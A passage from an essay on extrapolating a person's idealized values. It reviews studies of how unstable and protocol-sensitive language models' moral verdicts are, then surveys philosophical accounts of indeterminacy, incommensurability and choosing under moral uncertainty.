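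The model's picture of a person may also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relations like this and concluded that no single set of values could faithfully summarize the models' answers. So a designer who finds what Yudkowsky calls muddle in a run can't assume that the donor is muddled, because the contradiction may come from the model.

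### Four sources of variation

Even with the same record of the donor's views, runs can differ for four reasons. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so repeating a question may produce a different answer. The wording of the question or the story may also affect the answer. The reasoning protocol may too, including where the instructions appear and whether the model explains itself before or after giving a verdict. Finally, models differ because companies train them on different data and in different ways. Repeating a run with identical settings measures only the variation from random word choice.

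*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* covers all four. The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each gave every post one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed.

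Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three rewrites made trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Six added persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two changed the point of view, one by retelling the story in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts.

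The researchers also varied the protocol. In the standard version, they asked the model for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed this order, and another moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. In a third, they gave the model only the story and used a classifier to identify whom the reply blamed.

The table shows how often each change reversed or otherwise altered a verdict. The first row shows how often three repeats of the original question did not all produce the same verdict.

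| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three repeats) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
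| Story only | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

Trivial edits had about as much effect as repeating the question, or slightly more. The comparison isn't exact, because the first row counts a post if any of three answers differs, while the other rows compare one new answer with the usual one. The noise from repetition would be lower than 8.3% if it were measured the same way as the other rows.

The effect of the protocol also depended on the model. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, so an ensemble that used only Claude would make the placement of instructions seem to matter little.

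In 58% of the verdict changes that followed a rewrite, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse. In one post, a man described asking his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across the whole data set, self-justification raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

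### How much did the protocol matter?

The data support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the protocol mattered more than anything else they varied. The rates for the three alternative protocols come from 100 original posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among four categories. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contains a larger share of ambiguous posts, on which verdicts change easily, so the table exaggerates the gap between the effect of changing the protocol and the effect of rewriting the posts.

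The figure of 55% for the story alone also includes errors by the classifier, which was too quick to decide that a reply contained no verdict. Two human readers agreed only moderately on which of the five categories a reply belonged to, but much better on whether it blamed the narrator. The change in behaviour was still large, since the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

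Some of the 24.3% in the point-of-view result may also reflect changes to the question rather than the change of narrator. The models received different answer labels with the retold stories, and the instructions no longer mentioned the forum, which has its own customs about blame.

A designer still has good reason to vary these settings. The interviewer has to record the donor's views either in the donor's own words or in a neutral summary, and nobody can say which is correct. The designer also has to decide whether the model scores the options before or after explaining them. Scoring first can lead the model to justify a quick answer, so most designers would probably prefer the explanation first, but that preference is a judgment about good reasoning that the ensemble should test.

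The language a model reasons in also matters. According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models draw on the same broad moral values in different languages but emphasize them differently. References to loyalty, authority and sanctity varied more between languages than references to care did, especially in the later steps of the reasoning. The result of an extrapolation is the conclusion of the reasoning, so variation in those later steps would directly affect it.

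### Letting the model choose its moral framework

Designers who do not want to pick a moral theory could leave the choice to the model. *MET* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) presents a two-step method for this. The model first selects the "grounds" that seem relevant to a situation from a list of 37, which includes deontology, care ethics, several ways to handle conflicts between values and several ways to handle moral uncertainty. It then reasons from the selected grounds to a verdict.

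This makes the moral framework part of the result, and the choice of framework was unstable. Agreement between the same model's selections under different random seeds had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.468, and agreement between models was 0.259. The selections also differed between languages. For one situation, the model chose reasoning from first principles in English and contractarianism in Korean.

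Models then used only some of the grounds they had selected. In one test case, an ethics commission had reprimanded a fire chief for planning to take wood from trees his crew had cut down. The model had to say whether punishing him was acceptable to a character who valued both ethical public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. The intended answer was "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B selected ten grounds but mentioned only two, both favouring punishment, and answered that it was acceptable. Across 20 English cases, it used 52% of the grounds it had selected. Further training raised this to 61%, but the model sometimes mentioned more grounds without weighing them against each other.

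The task is closer to value extrapolation than most moral tests are, because the model has to reason from someone else's stated values. Lee and colleagues measured success with F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when a model gives an answer wrongly and when it misses cases where that answer was right. On their six-language test, Qwen3-4B scored 58.8 both with and without the list of grounds. Training raised the score to 62.8. Careful selection of grounds added little, since selecting them at random lowered the trained model's score by about two points at most. All three models they tested were small, and larger ones may apply a person's values more reliably. But if a model makes many mistakes in applying values written out for it, there is little reason to trust its conclusions about how those values would develop.

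### Merging the judgments of several models

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, looked for a consensus among models. They used short, neutral summaries of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas. Each model scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the behaviour was under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

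The method assumes that every combination of dilemma and theory has a hidden yes-or-no answer. It starts with a guess at these answers and estimates how each model scores the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. It then uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change. A model gets more influence if its scores clearly separate the two kinds of case.

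The scores of the first four models only modestly separated behaviour that the consensus accepted from behaviour it rejected. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 for accepted behaviour and 0.42 for rejected behaviour, while Llama-2-13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched the consensus with F1 scores between 78 and 89, depending on the theory. Llama-2-13B scored only 38 on deontology and 42 on utilitarianism.

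To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the fake model matched the consensus better than any real one, because its extreme scores outweighed their cautious ones. Their method gave it almost no weight. The method can therefore detect random answers, but a model that consistently disagreed for good reasons could also lose influence. The method estimates reliability only from the models' own scores, so a shared mistake can make a model look reliable. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness.

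They also retrained how Llama-2-13B represented the words for its two weakest theories, which raised its agreement with the consensus from 38 to 59 on deontology and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. These gains show that the model could learn the pattern in the consensus. The researchers take this as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but the model could also learn a consistent prejudice. An ensemble designer should measure disagreement before any such retraining, because it would remove the variation that the ensemble is meant to reveal.

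The method failed on a group of four Llama models. They agreed so little on deontology and utilitarianism that retraining one of them lowered its agreement. So models from one family don't always agree, at least when they are small and uncertain.

### Models that deliberate in groups

Solitary and group reflection gave opposite results in some of the donor's invented runs. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested how group discussion affects real models. The two researchers, who also ran the Reddit rewriting study, chose 1,000 posts on which the forum's readers had disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them for up to four rounds. The study included about 30,000 debates, counting those with additional open-source models.

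In the parallel format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and then gave verdicts again. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on 66% of the posts and still disagreed after four rounds on 9%. Claude changed its first verdict in 28% of the debates and GPT-4.1 in only 3%. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% of the debates and Gemini in 41%.

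In the sequential format, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. Seeing one verdict earlier in the round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict by about 9, but had almost no effect on Claude's. GPT-4.1 was therefore the most likely of the three models to follow another's verdict in this format, although it was the least likely to change its verdict in the other.

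Groups of three models reached consensus on virtually every post in the sequential format. This is weak evidence that their answer was the best one, because the outcome depended heavily on which model answered first. Models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values, so they did not merely copy the verdict. But a model that adopts a verdict because another model gave it may then generate reasons to support it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and note that newer reasoning models may behave differently.

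*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares the moral judgments six models make alone with those they make in groups of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, every model found the harm more acceptable in a group. After the discussion, the researchers asked each model for an argument and a score from 1 to 7, and told it that the others would not see them. An extrapolation procedure that uses group discussion could also ask for private answers, which would help separate real changes of mind from going along with the group.

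*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of how group discussion loses facts and makes opinions more uniform, compared the group's vote with the answer that the underlying model gave immediately, with no explanation. A designer could use the same comparison as another check on the donor's simulated discussion. If the discussion always ended at the model's immediate answer, the designer would have little reason to think it had contributed anything.

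### Extrapolating from nine centuries of text

An earlier project treated extrapolation as forecasting. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worried that AI systems trained on present-day preferences would entrench present-day moral mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two models for each of nine centuries. They asked 5,104 questions to compare the models' values and condensed the answers into 19 numbers.

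The algorithms had three tasks: following values as they changed from century to century, predicting later values from earlier ones, and interacting with simulated humans whose values they also influenced. The simplest algorithms retrained an AI on each century's preferences in turn. Extrapolating algorithms extended the pattern of past changes into the future. One version used the differences between successive centuries, and a more elaborate one used the differences between those differences.

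The more elaborate extrapolation helped or hurt depending on how the researchers trained the AI, a technical choice with no obvious moral meaning. On the prediction task, it raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5 when they trained with a separate model of human preferences, but lowered it from 31.7 to 30.1 when they trained directly on the preferences. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflected historical values only to a limited degree. The texts were also almost entirely in English.

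This procedure estimates where a society's values are heading, whether the cause is better arguments, new technology or conquest, and it has no idealization rule. The scoring rewards closeness to the values of later centuries, so a lasting moral decline would count as progress. The procedure could still be useful in an ensemble, because it relies on different evidence than a model that imagines one person reflecting does. Agreement between the two would be stronger evidence for a conclusion than agreement between two similar prompts.

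Qiu's later work is closer to reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, of which he is the lead author, describes an algorithm that starts with a model's answers to many questions. It repeatedly picks one question and asks the model to answer it again in light of all its other current answers. The answers gradually become more coherent in the paper's sense, meaning easier to predict from each other. For the donor, a designer could keep her firmest judgments fixed and have the model revise the remaining answers to cohere with them.

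The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this kind of search gives the best guarantee of accuracy for its class of methods. The guarantee requires that the original model approximates the source of the correct answers well. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may do so for factual questions. But nobody has correct answers about the donor's reflected values to check the model against, and the algorithm might pull an unusual person towards what people commonly write. The theory also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which the authors acknowledge is only approximately true of language models, so an ensemble would still need to vary the order.

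### Verdicts and extrapolated values

In most of these experiments, a model judges a stranger's behaviour in a single reply or after a few rounds of debate. It doesn't predict what a particular person would value after learning more, so the rates of disagreement can't serve as estimates for value extrapolation. Variation might shrink as a model works through more arguments, or small early differences might grow, as they did in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations. The experiments do help identify settings to vary. Changing the point of view altered a quarter of verdicts, so a designer can't assume it won't matter in a longer run.

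Agreement between models is also hard to interpret, because they are trained on much of the same text. Famous moral dilemmas appear in textbooks, articles and blogs, along with the usual answers. Models that agree about these dilemmas may be reproducing answers from the same sources.

Designers could investigate this by giving the model the donor's views in one run and the opposite views in another. If the model recommends option B both times, the arguments may have persuaded both simulated people, or the model may favour B whatever anyone believes. Repeating the runs without the arguments would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still recommends B both times, the arguments did not produce the agreement.

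### Would better models and longer reflection help?

Much of this variation could plausibly disappear as models improve. People who answer in a hurry are easily swayed by wording, and more time helps them notice what matters. More capable models should likewise make fewer mistakes and recognize when two stories describe the same conflict.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with their reasoning mode off and then on. In both modes, each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of differently worded scenarios. Reasoning made three of the five models less likely to change a verdict when only details such as a person's nationality or age changed.

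Reasoning barely affected overall agreement between the models. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges, and found 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, with agreement improving on ten and getting worse on four. The increase could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.36. Madur also selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so agreement would tend to rise on a second test even if reasoning had no effect. Reasoning produced a dissenter in four of the other 79 scenarios, where the models had been unanimous.

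This was a weak test of longer reflection because Claude averaged only 33 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. But the other evidence is no more encouraging. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports that switching on reasoning left the preferences of GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B largely unchanged. In the Reddit rewriting study, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. They agreed least on the posts where they most often rechecked their conclusions, probably because difficult cases prompt more rechecking.

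Larger models may deliberate more consistently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of its debates, compared with 8% to 15% for a version with 70 billion. However, more agreement among capable models could mean that they share more of their mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found on questions with known answers.

Better reasoning should reduce variation that comes from mistakes, such as a verdict that changes when the weather in the story does, but it won't necessarily remove variation that comes from different defensible settings. Freivogel's simulated agents never misread a sentence or overlooked an implication, yet in most pairs where each agent reached a single full equilibrium, the two equilibria differed. Likewise, a very capable model that follows the donor's instructions exactly may reach one conclusion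 when she asks it to favour simple principles and another when she asks it to respect her intuitions.

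## Treating disagreement among procedures as indeterminacy

Suppose better models removed every mistake from the donor's eight runs, and B and C still came first in four each. She might conclude that there is no fact about which is better for her, or that one is better and half the runs failed to find it.

### Mistakes and missing facts

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference with a promise. At a party, you told Mary that you would vote for her in an election, but you now prefer her rival. In one version, you can't remember whether you actually promised. There is a fact about whether you did, and a recording of the party would reveal it. In another version, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising. A recording would not help, because you already know everything it would show.

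Disagreement between runs can resemble either version. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, at least four of the donor's eight runs are wrong about B and C. An idealizing subjectivist thinks the donor's idealized attitudes make the options valuable. On this view, if all eight procedures idealize her equally well, nothing could make B better than C, or C better than B.

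These theories do not by themselves settle whether disagreement among procedures is indeterminacy. A subjectivist can still reject a run in which the donor misread a figure. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth can accept that it has gaps. For example, a rule against breaking promises may not cover borderline promises. Freivogel's conclusion that reflective equilibrium can justify several views is compatible with both readings, because two people can both reason well even if only one is right.

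Experiments can show that some disagreement comes from mistakes. If an argument dropped out of the group discussions halfway through, the designer can restore it and repeat those runs. The designer can also show each reflecting donor the others' conclusions and reasons. If those who favoured C usually change their minds, and still approve of the change after rereading their original reasons, they had probably overlooked something.

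Disagreement that survives these checks is harder to interpret. We would expect it if there were no fact to find, but also if there were a fact that was very hard to find. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that even a vague word like "bald" has an exact boundary that we cannot discover. The same could be true of "better". Agreement doesn't settle the question either, because it may come from a shared psychology or shared training data. More runs can reveal mistakes, but they can't prove that there is no fact to find.

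If the donor suspects that the procedures disagree because of mistakes, she has reason to pay for more checking before she gives. If she is convinced that no fact exists about which answer is correct, she would learn from more runs only how widely the admissible procedures differ.

### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine set out in 1975, is a theory of how to reason with vague words. For a row of colour patches that runs gradually from red to orange, supervaluationists consider every way to draw an exact boundary between red and not red, and call each one a sharpening. They discard any sharpening that gets a clear case wrong, or that counts one patch as red but not a redder one. A claim is determinately true if it is true on all the remaining sharpenings, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

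In the donor's example, the vague phrase is "better for this donor after reflection". Each admissible procedure is one way to make it precise. If the eight runs are the complete list, some claims come out as follows:

| Claim | Runs in which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C is better than A | 8 | Determinately true |
| B is better than A | 6 | Indeterminate |
| B is better than C | 4 | Indeterminate |
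| B and C are equally good | 0 | Determinately false |
| Either B or C is the best option | 8 | Determinately true |
| If B is better than C, it is also better than A | 8 | Determinately true |

The donor can therefore rule out A without settling any of the choice points. "Either B or C is the best option" is determinately true because the winner of every run is either B or C, even though neither "B is the best option" nor "C is the best option" is determinately true. Supervaluationists accept this result, which may seem odd, because it lets them keep the ordinary rules of logic for vague claims.

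Some of them also speak of degrees of truth, which they calculate as the share of sharpenings on which a claim is true. "B is better than C" would then be true to degree 0.5. Like any other count of runs, this figure would rise if a designer added slight variants of run 8. Determinate truth does not have that weakness, since duplicating runs cannot break unanimity. However, a single new procedure that ranked A above C would make "C is better than A" indeterminate.

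That makes the boundary of the ensemble very important, and "admissible" is itself vague. If the new procedure were borderline admissible, it would be indeterminate whether "C is better than A" is determinately true. A designer can report which conclusions depend on such borderline procedures, but supervaluationism doesn't determine which procedures are admissible.

### Incommensurability and parity

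Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither seems better and they don't seem equally good. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, gives the example of choosing between an adventurous career and a secure one. The secure career is better if it pays extremely well, and the adventurous one is better if the secure one pays very little. For a range of salaries in between, neither may seem better. The two careers can't be equally good throughout this range, because if they were equal at one salary, any pay rise would make the secure career better.

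B and C behave the same way. If C's score rose from 4.5 to 4.6 in every run, B and C would each still win four runs.

On Broome's account, "better" is vague, and in the middle range it is indeterminate which career is better. On the rival account, it is definite that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) associates this account mainly with the philosopher Joseph Raz. Ruth Chang adds that such options may still be comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity and thinks belongs alongside better, worse and equal. If B and C were on a par, there would be a fact about how they compare, so parity is not a form of indeterminacy.

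Broome's main argument against a definite middle range concerns its edges, which are presumably blurred. If so, at some salaries near the upper edge, the adventurous career is definitely not better, but it is unclear whether the secure one is. Broome thought this advantage was enough to make the secure career better, just as a similar advantage would be enough to decide who deserves a prize. He called this the collapsing principle. If it is correct, a definite middle range must have exact edges, and it is hard to believe that a one-dollar raise would take someone across one.

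In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome concedes that the collapsing principle has exceptions. He accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination for Elson than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

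Broome still favours vagueness, partly because it explains why the comparison seems to change gradually within the middle range. In the donor's example, C has a score of 4.5 and beats B in four of the eight runs. It would beat B in six with a score of 6.5, and in all eight with any score above 10. If C were on a par with B throughout the middle range, the gradual change would need another explanation. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and describes a formal model that includes both.

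The donor's runs can't help settle this debate, because each run ends in scores, and one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. A designer who wants to detect parity should let the reflecting donor answer "neither is better, and they are not equal". If she gave that answer in all eight runs, parity would describe the result better than indeterminacy. If she still preferred B in four runs and C in the other four, Broome's account would fit better.

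### Carlsmith's case for tolerance

Carlsmith argues that even a lot of indeterminacy may be tolerable. Many useful words are vague, and some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person can have. Idealized selves who disagree about many things may also agree in rejecting some options. Carlsmith thinks none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him, whichever of them he consulted.

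He also suggests that nearly all of these selves might deserve more trust than his present self. If so, the donor would have a reason to follow any of the eight runs over her first impulse.

Agreement against eating bricks is not very useful, because nobody would run an ensemble to decide that. People usually take an option seriously because some plausible version of themselves might choose it, so unanimous rejection will be rarer among the options they consider. The donor's example shows that unanimous rejection can still happen there, since A is a reasonable cause that finishes behind C in every run.

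### Idealized selves as advisers

Carlsmith then questions whether idealized selves have any authority beyond what a person chooses to give them. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how different choices would turn out. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is, which makes it easier to trust. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

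He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, change its own mind and build a civilization. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to it, but his confidence would fade as its values became harder to understand. Eventually, he could no longer find out whether the ghosts had gone wrong by his own standards, and he would have to decide whether to keep following them. He regards that decision as creating a standard more than discovering one.

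Carlsmith makes the same point about a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. The friend would have to choose even if every procedure converged on the same villain.

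If no standard governs these choices, they may be arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply, but he expects that we can at least distinguish them from picking one of two identical cakes, because the person is not indifferent to the result. His view also still counts some responses as mistakes, such as Alfred's concern for a robot he takes for a puppy. But it gives up much of what extrapolation seemed to offer, because the procedure no longer settles which of Harriet's conflicting desires she should act on.

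This view suggests that a system acting on extrapolated values should give the actual person a chance to refuse. Similarly, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system should leave options open and wait for those decisions. But waiting is not always neutral. The donor's reserve, option C, keeps her choice open but is worse than acting now in half of the runs.

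### The wager on convergence

Some people argue that we should act as if the procedures converge even if we doubt it. If they do converge, a person who relies on their present convictions may miss the right answer. If they don't, no outcome is more correct than any other, so the person loses nothing by deferring to reflection. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, with convergence in place of God's existence.

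Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays defending moral anti-realism, replies that the argument works only for people whose values are still unsettled. A person with firm convictions has something to lose, because they might give up a cause they consider worth fighting for to follow the more or less arbitrary result of some procedure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor is already devoted to people alive now. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the procedures converge on something else, in which case deferring to them would gain her 10 points. Otherwise, deferring would leave her with whatever conclusion her chosen procedure happened to reach, which would be 3 points worse by her present standards. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and the expected loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, so she should keep her present commitment. The wager assumes that the loss is zero,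 which would be true if she had no settled view.

This calculation requires a common scale for gains under convergence and losses without it. Gloor argues that there is one, because in both cases people are drawn to the principles or goals that appeal to them when they reflect as well as they can. Convergence would mean that other careful thinkers felt the same appeal, but their agreement is not what made the goal worth pursuing. He compares this with athletes who discover that "fitness" can mean the body of a marathon runner or a sprinter. An athlete who loves marathons has no reason to stop training for them just because other athletes reasonably prefer sprints.

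People who think values matter only if they are independently true will reject this common scale. They will regard the donor's 3 points as worthless unless her cause is the right one. Firm convictions can also come from ignorance, and many past societies were confident about practices we now consider terrible. Gloor accepts that people who don't yet understand the alternatives should remain open-minded. As a middle course, he suggests that people use reflection to fill in the parts of their values that are still uncertain, but only with procedures they expect to leave their main convictions intact.

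Another weakness of the wager is that outcomes may not all be equally good even if the procedures don't converge overall. The donor's runs disagree about B and C, but all rank C above A. Someone who defers to reflection may therefore benefit from partial agreement without full convergence.

### Choosing under indeterminacy

If no fact settles whether B or C is better, the donor still has to do something with her money. Williams (2014) studies this kind of choice in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, using a science-fiction case. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that changes people so much that it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the man who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about his own welfare. He can spend the last of his money on a party, or invest it so that Omega becomes rich. Investing is clearly better if he is Omega, and the party is clearly better if he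 isn't.

Williams starts with a rule called Caprice, which permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse. Suppose he invests, and a broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels. Cancelling is best if he is not Omega, so Caprice seems to permit that too. The table shows how good each complete course of action would be for him.

| Course of action | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
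|---|---|---|
| Refuse to invest | 10 | −90 |
| Invest and keep the investment | 100 | −100 |
| Invest, then cancel | 5 | −95 |

Each step was best on one sharpening, but investing and then cancelling is worse than refusing, whoever Omega is, because Alpha loses half of his party money and gets nothing for it.

The donor could make the same mistake. Suppose she has pledged her money to C, and she loses 0.1 points each time she changes the pledge. On Monday she follows run 8 and switches to B. On Tuesday she follows run 2 and switches back. She ends up with C again, but her result is now worth 4.3 in every run instead of the original 4.5. A system that picked an admissible procedure at random before each decision could lose value in this way indefinitely.

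Williams's remedy is to keep a record of the sharpenings not yet ruled out, and to remove any that would have advised against what the person has done. When the donor switches to B, she removes runs 1, 2, 4 and 5. The remaining four all advise her to stay with B. If she later discovers that some of those runs were missing an argument, she can reconsider, because correcting a mistake is different from changing her mind arbitrarily.

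This remedy gives early decisions a lot of influence. Three of the four remaining runs use the simple prior, so the donor's choice about one gift will push her later decisions towards simple principles, although she never chose those principles themselves. Williams describes two ways to understand what she is doing. The record may only keep her actions consistent while she remains undecided, or she may have made up her mind on arbitrary grounds and now believe that B is better.

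*Indeterminate Oughts* defends the second interpretation and explains why such a choice can be permissible. On this account, an act is permissible if it is not determinately wrong. Anyone who criticized the donor for choosing B would have to assume that C is better, which is as arbitrary as her own assumption. A neutral critic would have no grounds for complaint. The donor may still feel uneasy, because the process that led her to B could just as easily have led her to C. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams applies the same theory to ordinary conflicts between values.

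The philosopher Adam Elga raised a problem for this approach. Suppose Alpha can earn a few dollars by waiting five minutes before he decides whether to invest. Waiting seems to have no downside. But if he expects to choose at random later, waiting is worth only 56 on the sharpening where investing now is worth 100, and −94 on the one where refusing now is worth −90. Waiting is therefore not the best option on either sharpening. Williams replies that Alpha should evaluate waiting as part of a plan on each sharpening. The best plan is to wait and then invest on one sharpening, and to wait and then refuse on the other, so both plans include waiting.

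The reply doesn't help if Alpha tosses a coin, because then he has no later choice to plan. Williams accepts that his theory forbids the coin toss even though choosing at random would give the same odds, and he calls this result intriguing and puzzling. The theory also forbids most compromises. Suppose the donor could split her gift between B and C, and the result was worth the average of their scores. The split would not come first in any run. But the most she could lose by following the wrong run would be 2.75 points, compared with 4.5 if she gave everything to B and 5.5 if everything went to C, so a cautious donor has good reason to want a rule that permits splitting.

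She could also decide based on her present commitments. If she has supported work for future generations for years, that gives her a reason to choose B that a random pick would not, and deciding this way will probably also keep her later choices consistent. She would use the commitment only to choose between options that the admissible procedures leave open, so it doesn't have to determine which procedures are admissible.

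The harder case is a donor whose strongest commitment is to people alive now. Every run ranks A below C, so an idealizing subjectivist who accepts the eight procedures has to say that funding A would be a mistake. If the donor's idealized selves are only advisers, she can listen to all eight and still fund A.

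## Combining the results by vote, bargain or weighted average

If the donor does not want to choose arbitrarily between B and C, she could give all eight runs some influence over the decision. A rule for doing so is called a metanormative method. Philosophers developed most of these methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct.

### Choosing a dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the methods using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence, or degree of confidence, between four moral views.

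| View | Credence | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, curry |

Under the method called My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the view she finds most likely and orders the pie. But the result depends on how she counts views. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism would have to follow egoism if they split the 90% equally among ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism.

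My Favourite Option avoids this problem by choosing the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. But this method ignores the stakes. If only human welfare matters, Kira loses a little pleasure by skipping the pie, while on the other views eating it would be seriously wrong.

To take the stakes into account, Kira could maximize expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a view favours an option. For each dish, she would multiply each view's number by her credence in that view, then add up the results. Newberry and Ord give no numbers, but they think the curry would probably win, because it is the only dish that no view strongly condemns.

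### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another method in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. To use it, Kira imagines a parliament of a hundred delegates, with 40, 30, 10 and 20 seats for her four views. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom published a short, informal description in 2009. In his example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves. But they might give part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away their influence on other matters to get this.

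Newberry and Ord were the first to state the idea formally. They worried that under majority rule a bloc with 51 seats could ignore everyone else. So their delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party might then win, which gives the larger parties a reason to offer it a compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never do. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry.

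Newberry and Ord count this tendency to compromise as an advantage over maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Suppose two views each score their own favourite option 10 and the other's favourite 0, and both score a compromise 4. No matter how Kira divides her credence between them, one of the extremes has an expected score of at least 5, so the compromise never wins. But a fair coin toss between the extremes has an expected score of 5 on both views, so only someone who wants to avoid the risk would prefer the compromise.

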